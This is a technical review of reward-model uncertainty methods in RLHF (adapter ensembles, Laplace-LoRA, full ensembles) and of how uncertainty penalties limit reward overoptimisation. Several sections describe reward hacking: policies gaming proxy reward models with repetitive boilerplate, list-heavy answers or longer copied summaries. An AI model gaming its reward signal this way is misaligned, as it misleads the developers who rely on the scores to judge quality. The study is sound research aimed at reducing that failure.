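# LoRA-adapter ensembles and Laplace-LoRA posteriors for preference reward models

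## Reward models, their uncertainty and low-rank adapters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how well people would like the response. Developers train it on human preferences and then use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and costly to score every output of a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model against these scores. Because the reward model learns from a finite set of judgements, it overrates some responses, and the language model drifts towards them during tuning.

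One precaution is to estimate how uncertain each score is and lower the uncertain ones. A full ensemble trains all the weights of several reward models separately and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty, but each added model requires more compute and memory. Two methods reduce these requirements by keeping one large network, the backbone, and representing uncertainty in small trainable matrices attached to it, called LoRA adapters. An adapter ensemble trains several adapters and uses the disagreement among their rewards. Laplace-LoRA trains one adapter and fits a Gaussian distribution around its weights. Experiments are needed to show how closely either method matches a full ensemble's estimate, and the result depends on some details of how reward models learn.

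### From pairs to scores

The training data consist of pairs. For a prompt $x$, a labeller sees two responses and picks the better one; call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The network is usually a pretrained language model with a linear layer on top, which turns the last hidden layer into the reward $r(x,y)$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, follow this convention. The Bradley-Terry model links the rewards to the labeller's choice:

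$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset. A pair ranked correctly with a lead of 2 has a loss of about 0.13, while a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin has a loss of 2.13, so wrongly ranked pairs have more influence on the weights. The data contain no labels for the absolute quality of a response.

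Once trained, the reward model can serve in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model (the policy, in this literature) produces $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights stay as they were. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so that high-reward responses become more likely. The usual objective is

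$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before optimisation and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log of how much more probable they have become. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

### Overoptimisation

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of reward overoptimization. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, a policy trained for a long time with reinforcement learning names no company. Its answer starts with stiff sentences about donations and transparency, then repeats phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model used in training scores this text 7.1, while a larger reward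 model, which stands in for human judgement, scores it −0.9. The two scales may have different zeros, so the 8-point gap is not meaningful by itself. The training curves are better evidence, because the first model's score kept climbing while the larger model's score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

The vocabulary for this comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and most of these pairs served to train much smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and watched the gold score. Overoptimisation is the stretch in which the proxy score still rises and the gold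 score falls. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under best-of-n sampling fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

a curve that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Under reinforcement learning a form with $\beta \log d$ in place of $\beta d$ fitted better. In both cases the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

For best-of-n sampling most studies do not measure the KL divergence. They compute it from $n$:

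$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and can be far too high. For example, if a policy has only two possible responses, equally likely and one better than the other, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time as $n$ grows. The true divergence then levels off at $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when repeats among the $n$ samples are rare. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. Repeats are usually very rare among long free-form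 answers but may not be among short factual ones.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to make the same progress, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

In the simplest account that Gao and colleagues consider, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, so picking the response with the highest proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. The gold score never falls in this account. An actual decline requires errors that vary more across responses, such as large errors on unusual responses far from the training data. An uncertainty penalty therefore helps only if the estimated uncertainty is larger where the proxy is more wrong,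 because subtracting the same amount from every response's score leaves their order unchanged.

### Limited data and divided labellers

A preference can be hard to predict because labellers disagree or because the reward model has been trained on too little data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and some of its experiments simulate this disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels. Uncertainty from too little data is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it.

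If 60% of labellers prefer one response to another, the corresponding reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, however many labellers are asked. With 10 labels split six to four, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.65, so even its sign is uncertain. With 1,000 labels in the same ratio, the standard error is 0.065. Epistemic uncertainty is ten times smaller, although the labellers disagree just as much. A single reward model predicts a probability of 0.6 in both cases, so a second quantity is needed to represent the epistemic uncertainty.

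Epistemic error is enough to limit optimisation on its own. The labels of Gao and colleagues contained no disagreement whatever, and their proxies were still open to overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, vary the amount of data more systematically, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, which treats gold rewards as independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, no policy can gain more than

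$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the starting policy. Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget is useless without more comparisons.

Their experiments support the dependence on data. As $M$ increased from 600 to 300,000 with noiseless labels, the peak gold score of the smallest proxy was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% over that range. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities changed 33.6% of them, but the same trend held with a slightly looser fit.

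A small proxy may be unable to represent the gold model's preferences, however much data it is trained on. Several small proxies of the same design may then make the same error without their predictions differing.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of a weight matrix $W_0$, which has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices. For an input vector $a$ the layer computes

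$$h = W_0 a + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A a,$$

where $B$ is $n_{\text{out}} \times r$, $A$ is $r \times n_{\text{in}}$, and the rank $r$ is small. The constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to the coefficient in the overoptimisation curve) only sets the scale of the update. The adapter for this layer has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable parameters. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and $r = 8$ that comes to 65,536, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself, or 0.4%.

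LoRA saves more storage as more adapters share one backbone. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of the 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the size of a saved checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB. They estimate that a hundred adapters and the backbone together take 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

Training starts with random Gaussian values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the network initially matches the pretrained one exactly. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for $B$ contains $A$ as a factor and the gradient for $A$ contains $B$. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) describes this point as a saddle and compares two ways to avoid it, making either $A$ or $B$ random. *Beyond Zero Initialization*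 (2025) reports that random values in both matrices did not reduce accuracy at a suitable variance, and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. A random $A$ with a zero $B$ is still the default, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

With the default initialization, every adapter in an ensemble leaves the backbone's function unchanged on the first step, whatever random values it receives in $A$. Any disagreement that comes from the adapters therefore has to arise during training, within a low-rank update to the same frozen weights. It is uncertain whether such an update allows enough disagreement. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried, whereas the 2026 paper describes it as often worse. Both judgements concern the quality of a single model, but an ensemble also needs its members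 to make different errors.

### From several rewards to one

Best-of-n sampling and PPO both require a single reward per response, so the ensemble members' rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ must be combined. Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt. Response P gets 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, while response Q gets 5.0, 1.0 and 0.9, perhaps because one member is inaccurate on responses like Q.

| Rule | Definition | P | Q |
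|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Lower confidence bound, $\beta = 1$ | $\bar r - \beta \cdot \mathrm{std}(r_i)$ | 1.84 | 0.39 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\bar r - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{var}(r_i)$ | 1.99 | 0.48 |

The mean ranks Q above P because of one inflated score, and every other rule ranks P first. Coste and colleagues call taking the minimum "worst-case optimization". It works as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune, but it can be too conservative. The two penalties need a coefficient, $\lambda$. If all the rewards double, the standard deviation also doubles but the variance quadruples, so with the same $\lambda$ the variance penalty becomes twice as large relative to the mean. Laplace-LoRA can use either penalty with a single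 adapter, taking the trained model's reward as the mean and the variance from the Gaussian.

### The undetermined constant

All the rules except the mean assume that the members' rewards are comparable, which preference training does not guarantee. The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant $C(x)$ to all the rewards for a prompt $x$ therefore does not change how well the model fits the data.

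If one ensemble member gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11, both members imply the same ranking and the same preference probability, $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Yet the standard deviation between the members is 5 for each response, which looks like high uncertainty.

So far the offset is harmless, since it lowers both responses' scores equally. Now suppose a third response gets 3 from the first member and 10 from the second. The first member ranks it best and the second ranks it worst, but its standard deviation is 3.5, the lowest of the three. The minimum scores are 2, 1 and 3, so the minimum rule selects the third response, as does the lower confidence bound with $\beta = 1$. Subtracting each member's average over the three responses leaves 0, −1 and 1 for the first member and 1, 0 and −1 for the second. The standard deviations become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and both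 rules now select the first response. The mean selects the first response with or without this subtraction.

Eisenstein and colleagues address the problem during training by adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$, which draws the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. In the two-response example, this would pull both members towards rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the constants agree on new prompts only as far as the networks generalise. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward is zero. This removes an offset common to all prompts, but not offsets that vary between prompts.

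## Ensembles of fully trained reward models

Full ensembles are the standard of comparison for adapter ensembles and Laplace-LoRA, and they usually lead to better responses than a single reward model. However, disagreement among their members is only loosely related to actual error, and it doesn't reveal errors that all the members make. A method that needs less compute could therefore match a full ensemble and still detect errors poorly.

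### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used full ensembles for active learning, in which an algorithm requests labels for the comparisons it rates as most informative. This should give a better reward model for the same number of human labels. Their reward models compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiments, plus a new random final layer. Training updated the whole network, using a random half of the comparisons at double weight for each member, a form of bootstrapping.

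Gleave and Irving tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label. At every step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The rules picked the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5, the one with the largest variance in predicted probability across ensemble members, or the one with the highest reward from a randomly chosen member. None of the rules gave significantly better test accuracy than picking at random.

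Poor uncertainty estimates were one possible cause, but the comparisons may also have all been about equally informative. To check the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons. They measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability. Comparing probabilities avoids the arbitrary constants in the rewards.

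The Spearman correlation measures how similarly error and variance across members rank the comparisons. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, and bootstrapping made no significant difference. The ensembles' average predictions on human labels were nevertheless well calibrated, so summaries given an 80% chance of winning won about 80% of the time. Good calibration of the overall probability is therefore not evidence that the epistemic part is right.

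A correlation of 0.36 is low, but even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 1, because it gives the typical size of an error, and an individual error can be close to zero even where the typical size is large. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and the estimate gives the variance of each one exactly. If the logarithm of that variance is normally distributed across comparisons with a standard deviation of 1, the rank correlation between the variance and the squared error is about 0.45. The highest possible correlation depends on how much the true uncertainty varies, which is unknown for these summaries.

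Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members are too similar because they all start from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the weights stay close to their pretrained values, which also limits how far the members can diverge. They suggest pretraining several language models, or training only a small part of the network so that many more members fit in memory. Adapter ensembles resemble the second suggestion, but their members still share one pretrained model.

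### Disagreement as a penalty

An estimate that tracks error weakly may still limit overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random initialisation of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

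With the 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. The gold score did not decline at any $n$ with either the minimum rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

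Much of the improvement came from averaging, though. Coste and colleagues report how often the response chosen with an ensemble had a higher gold score than the one chosen with a single member. With noisy labels and the 44-million-parameter proxies, the mean won 57.8% of the time, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. These differences are smaller than the variation among the single models. The penalty mattered more under PPO. It won 63.1% of the time and the mean 56.2% with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, and 59.0% and 50.8% with the 7-million-parameter proxies. An experiment therefore has to compare the penalised score with the unpenalised mean, as well as with a single model, to show that an uncertainty estimate is useful.

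PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimised the ensembles, although less than it did single models. For ensembles that used the minimum reward or a variance penalty, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline in gold score, and it barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced the final gold score considerably.

The variance among the members also grew during PPO. When the policy maximised their mean reward, the variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. A variance penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 held the increase to about 20%. The penalty thus kept the policy to responses on which the members agreed, and the higher gold scores suggest that those responses were better.

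Ordinary validation would not have identified the reward models prone to overoptimisation. In one set of five, the member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some members with lower losses did. Results improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but in most cases hardly changed from four to five.

In these experiments the gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the proxies could not learn the systematic mistakes of human labellers. The members of an ensemble would probably share such mistakes.

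### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data for two of their tasks, tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretraining ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five versions, while a fine-tuning ensemble combines all five from the same version.

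The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their choices of the best of 64 summaries differed much more. Two models with the same pretraining made the same choice 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining only 26%.

A larger T5 reward model scored the results. For best-of-64 sampling, it compared the chosen summary with an ordinary sample from the starting policy. The table also shows the average score it gave after reinforcement learning at two KL penalty strengths.

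| Reward used for summaries | Best-of-64 win rate, 3B | RL score at KL price 0.03, 770M | RL score at KL price 0.01, 770M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Lowering the KL penalty allows more optimisation. With 770-million-parameter members, this reduced the score for the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble but raised it for the pretraining ensemble. With 220-million-parameter members, even the pretraining ensemble overoptimised, and its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. At 3 billion parameters and the lower KL penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, 2.36 and 2.37, while a single model scored 1.73. Varying the pretraining seed thus gives an ensemble a clear advantage in some settings and almost none in others.

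The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have missed some of their errors. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, was not trained on those data. It also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

Penalising disagreement brought little benefit. For the 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensemble, subtracting one standard deviation lowered the best-of-64 win rate from 90.0% to 89.5%, and taking the minimum lowered it to 88.3%. With the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for small models. This would fit the results of Coste and colleagues, who used small proxies and often noisy labels. However, their 1.3-billion-parameter proxies also gained from the penalty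 under PPO.

### Errors that every member makes

Suppose a response has a true reward $q$, and write the error of member $i$ as a part $c$ common to all members plus an individual part $u_i$. The member's reward, the ensemble mean and the member's distance from the mean are then

$$r_i = q + c + u_i, \qquad \bar r = q + c + \bar u, \qquad r_i - \bar r = u_i - \bar u.$$

The common error $c$ cancels in the subtraction, so the variance among members contains only their individual errors, however large $c$ is. In the following example, three members score two responses to the same prompt, and all three overrate the list by about 1.5.

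| | Plain answer | List |
|---|---|---|
| True reward $q$ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Common error $c$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Individual errors $u_i$ | 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 |
| Members' rewards | 2.4, 1.7, 1.9 | 2.6, 2.4, 2.5 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.71 | 2.42 |
| Minimum | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Every rule selects the list, which is the worse response. Subtracting the standard deviation widens the list's lead from 0.5 to 0.71, because the members' scores vary less for the list. A larger coefficient would widen the lead further.

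Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this implies for averaging. If the common and individual errors are independent and each individual error has variance $v$, then across responses, for an ensemble of $k$ members,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{v}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{variance among members}] = \frac{k-1}{k}\,v.$$

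As $k$ grows, averaging removes the models' individual errors but not the error they share, while disagreement still measures only the individual errors. In a large ensemble, penalizing disagreement can therefore help only if the two kinds of error tend to be large on the same responses. This is plausible, but not guaranteed, for responses unlike the training data.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the common error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone. If the list in the example deserved 2.5 and the common error were zero, the three members' scores would be unchanged. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as new human labels or, for a mathematics problem, the correct answer.

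Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, roughly half did, and three of the five members produced a similar rise on their own. For Reddit summaries, the ensemble doubled the length of both the output and the longest passage copied from the source, although the training data only slightly favored longer summaries and copying. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such failures to extrapolation, because far from the training data all the members may extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

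The errors that ensemble members have in common depend on which parts of their training they share. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own choices an average reward of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. If errors from different seeds are independent, the fine-tuning seed accounts for an overestimate of about 0.25 and the pretraining seed for another 0.28. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed cannot detect the 0.28, because all its members share it. Adapters on one backbone and samples from a Laplace-LoRA posterior also share their pretraining, so neither method can detect this part of the error unless changes to the adapter happen to expose it.

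### Results from 2026

Newer experiments support the concern about shared errors. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging a panel of four existing reward models reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. With an average error correlation of $\rho$, $k$ models are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so 1.5 out of 4 corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.56$. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The panel's true equivalent may be higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured quality with another reward model, and random noise in its scores looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

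They avoided this difficulty in a test on 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. Five reward models were used to choose among 32 attempts at each problem. The plain mean of their scores selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the best single model for 9. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The test had little statistical power, since only 3% of the attempts were correct and most problems had no correct attempt.

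Full ensembles remain in use. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) estimates both the reward and its uncertainty from three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on bootstrap samples. It finds that keeping a policy closer to its starting point in an initial training phase can increase reward hacking later, a result about the policy's training rather than the quality of the ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula, but does not settle how accurate the members' disagreement is as a measure of uncertainty.

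Other recent work uses uncertainty estimates that need less compute, but does not compare them with full ensembles. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains several small networks on top of a frozen language model and uses their disagreement to select comparisons for labelling. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles of small networks, adapter ensembles and two other methods on accuracy and calibration. It finds that no method is consistently best, but it includes no full ensemble and does not optimise a policy against any of the estimates. Most of the evidence on full ensembles therefore still comes from the older experiments, and the largest models in those ensembles had 3 billion parameters.

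### Four tests of closeness

A method that uses fewer computational resources can match a full ensemble in at least four ways. The table defines a test for each and gives the results for full ensembles.

| Test | Quantity to compare | Result for full ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Average standard deviation of the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt | Depends on the model and data |
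| Rank correlation with error | Spearman correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error, measured against a gold model | 0.25 to 0.36 (Gleave and Irving) |
| Growth away from the training data | Uncertainty on the optimised policy's responses, divided by uncertainty on the starting policy's responses | Variance grows 2.5 to 3 times when PPO maximises the mean (Coste and colleagues) |
| Gold reward under a penalty | Gold score at the same $n$ or KL divergence, compared with the unpenalised mean | Higher under PPO (Coste and colleagues); about equal or lower in best-of-64 with 3B members (Eisenstein and colleagues) |

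The absolute size of the standard deviation matters least for optimisation. If a method gives half the standard deviation of a full ensemble on every response, doubling the coefficient in the lower confidence bound produces the same penalty. An error in size matters more when someone uses the standard deviation as an absolute margin or takes the coefficient from another study. Reward scales also have to match before standard deviations are compared, because the standard deviation changes with the scale.

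Such rescaling does not change the rank correlation, but pooling many prompts can make the correlation misleading. A method may correctly identify difficult prompts without identifying which response to a given prompt is overrated. Best-of-n sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is more relevant.

The rise in ensemble variance away from the training data should be compared with the rise in squared error. If the variance triples while the squared error rises tenfold, the variance has risen too little.

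The gold reward is the measure closest to the practical purpose, but it depends on more than the uncertainty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for instance, ran PPO with three full reward models and with a single network that had three output layers. Similar gold scores in such an experiment could mean that the two uncertainty estimates are similar, that averaging provides most of the benefit, or that both methods miss the same errors. A more accurate mean reward could also hide a worse uncertainty estimate. Measuring the rank correlation and the growth separately helps to distinguish these explanations.

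## An ensemble of three adapters on one reward model

Zhang and colleagues compared an adapter ensemble with separately trained reward models and with a design that needs even fewer parameters. In best-of-n sampling, responses chosen with the adapters were about as good as those chosen with separate models. The comparison measured only response quality, not how well disagreement among the adapters tracks error. It also depends on a first round of training that all the adapters share.

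### Three designs and a two-phase recipe

The designs differ in whether the members share the transformer, which computes features of the prompt and response, and whether they share the linear output layer on top.

| Design | Each member's own parts | Shared by all members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Transformer and output layer | Initial transformer weights only |
| Output-layer ensemble | Output layer | Transformer, trained together with the output layers |
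| Adapter ensemble | Output layer and LoRA adapter | Transformer, trained first and then frozen |

The full ensemble consists of separate models that differ in their random seeds. In the output-layer ensemble, all the output layers train together with one shared transformer, so every member influences the same transformer weights. Zhang and colleagues expected this to limit the members' diversity, so they gave each member a LoRA adapter that could also adjust the transformer slightly.

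Adapters alone did not work well. The starting transformer was a version of Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, that had learned to follow instructions but not to predict rewards. Training only adapters on this model gave poor reward models, according to Zhang and colleagues, who give no figures for the attempt. Their solution was to train the whole transformer first:

1. Attach $k$ output layers with random weights to the instruction-tuned transformer.
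2. Train the transformer and all the output layers together on one preference dataset.
3. Freeze the transformer and give each member one of the trained output layers and a new adapter.
4. Train each member's adapter and output layer separately on a second preference dataset.
5. To score a response, compute all $k$ rewards and combine them into one.

Both datasets come from AlpacaFarm, a set of data and models for RLHF research. The first contains noisy preferences from simulated annotators, and the second contains human preferences. The other two designs also used both datasets, but only the adapter ensemble used them in separate phases. Its training therefore ended on human labels alone, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for full training.

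Zhang and colleagues don't describe a comparison between a single adapter trained with the same recipe and a single fully trained reward model, so some of the adapter ensemble's advantage may come from the recipe rather than from having three members.

### What the first phase does to independence

Let $h$ be the features that the transformer computes for a response after the first phase, $g_i$ the change that member $i$'s adapter makes to them, and $w_i$ the weights of the member's output layer at the end of training. Writing $w_i$ as the average $\bar w$ over all members plus a difference $d_i$ gives

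$$r_i = w_i^\top (h + g_i) = \bar w^\top h + d_i^\top h + w_i^\top g_i.$$

The first term is the same for every member, so disagreement between members cannot reveal errors in it. Suppose the noisy first-phase labels favour long answers. All the members then start the second phase with the same bias towards length. Training on the human labels may correct this bias, but every member uses the same human labels, so the corrections may also be similar, and any remaining bias is common to all three.

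Adapters on one backbone share any errors that come from its pretraining. In the two-phase recipe they also share part of their fine-tuning, so an adapter ensemble would probably expose less error than a full ensemble with the same pretraining. The size of this difference is unknown.

The output layers also become more alike during training. With fixed features, let $z$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other response. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes an output layer's weights as follows:

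$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w_i^\top z)\big)\, z.$$

If one output layer gives the preferred response a lead of 2 and another gives it a lead of 1, the factors in brackets are 0.12 and 0.27. The second layer therefore moves further along $z$, which narrows the gap between the two leads. Neither layer moves at right angles to $z$. Over a whole dataset, training reduces disagreement in directions that occur often and leaves the initial random differences in directions that occur rarely.

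Disagreement used to estimate epistemic uncertainty should be greater on unfamiliar features. However, the amount of disagreement on those features depends on the random starting weights, which are unrelated to how wrong the rewards are. An output layer also cannot make up for information that the features lack.

The adapters add another source of disagreement, but each initially leaves the transformer's features unchanged. *POETS* (2026), a study of ensembles of language-model policies, warns that adapters on a shared backbone may fail to diversify, and recommends separate learning rates for the adapters and the backbone. In its best configuration, with Qwen3-8B, a measure of how much the policies' output distributions differ came close to its maximum after 5% of the training budget and then slowly declined.

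Adapters on one backbone can therefore behave very differently. However, POETS trains policies, so this does not establish that adapter-based reward models make independent errors. Two members can give different scores while both overrate the same kind of response. The adapters' rank also limits how far they can change the features, and Zhang and colleagues omit it from their list of training settings.

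Correlation between the members' errors matters more than the number of members. By the formula for the equivalent number of independent models, three members are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to only 1.15 at a correlation of 0.8. Measuring each member's errors against a gold model's scores would give the correlation. A simpler check would be to count how often two members choose the same response in best-of-n sampling, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for full reward models.

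### Output layers without adapters

Ahmed and colleagues tested the output-layer ensemble under PPO in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. Their policy and proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Each ensemble had three members and used the minimum of their rewards.

With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. With three output layers on one transformer, the policy reached gold scores similar to those with three separate models, averaged over three runs. This suggests that even an ensemble whose members can disagree very little can limit overoptimisation.

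However, the two ensembles were also trained differently. The separate models were trained for three passes through the preference data, because one pass didn't prevent overoptimisation, while the output-layer ensemble needed only one. Since the number of passes alone could determine whether the separate models worked, the similar gold scores are weak evidence that the two designs estimate uncertainty equally well. Ahmed and colleagues also ran PPO only with the ensemble's minimum reward, so the mean might have done just as well.

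Ahmed and colleagues compared the calibration of the preference probabilities implied by different ways of combining the three rewards. Taking the minimum reward gave miscalibrated probabilities, but its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those probabilities implied. They regard this caution as useful. They also suggest that using more than three output layers may add more noise than diversity.

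### Results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

Zhang and colleagues judged responses with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each one with a response from a GPT-3 model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chooses the response being judged over the GPT-3 response. Every ensemble had three members, and the main experiments used the mean of their rewards.

For best-of-n sampling, Zhang and colleagues tried $n = 50$, 100 and 200 and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. The ensembles consistently had higher win rates than a single reward model. The ensemble of separate models and the adapter ensemble did best, ahead of the output-layer ensemble. They plot the win rates with standard errors but do not tabulate them.

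This is the most direct evidence in the study that adapters can replace separate models, and the reward models are larger than the 3-billion-parameter ones that Eisenstein and colleagues used. But the optimisation was mild. The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 2.9 to 4.3 nats for these values of $n$, compared with 8.4 nats for $n = 12{,}500$, the largest value that Coste and colleagues used. An adapter ensemble could match separate models at $n = 200$ and still allow overoptimisation sooner as $n$ increases further.

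For PPO, Zhang and colleagues used five random seeds and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, and tested the policy every 100 training steps. The adapter ensemble again had the highest win rates. They write that they could not run PPO with separate models because that would have required loading several large reward models at once.

They then scored the final PPO policies on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations in which a language model rates each answer out of 10.

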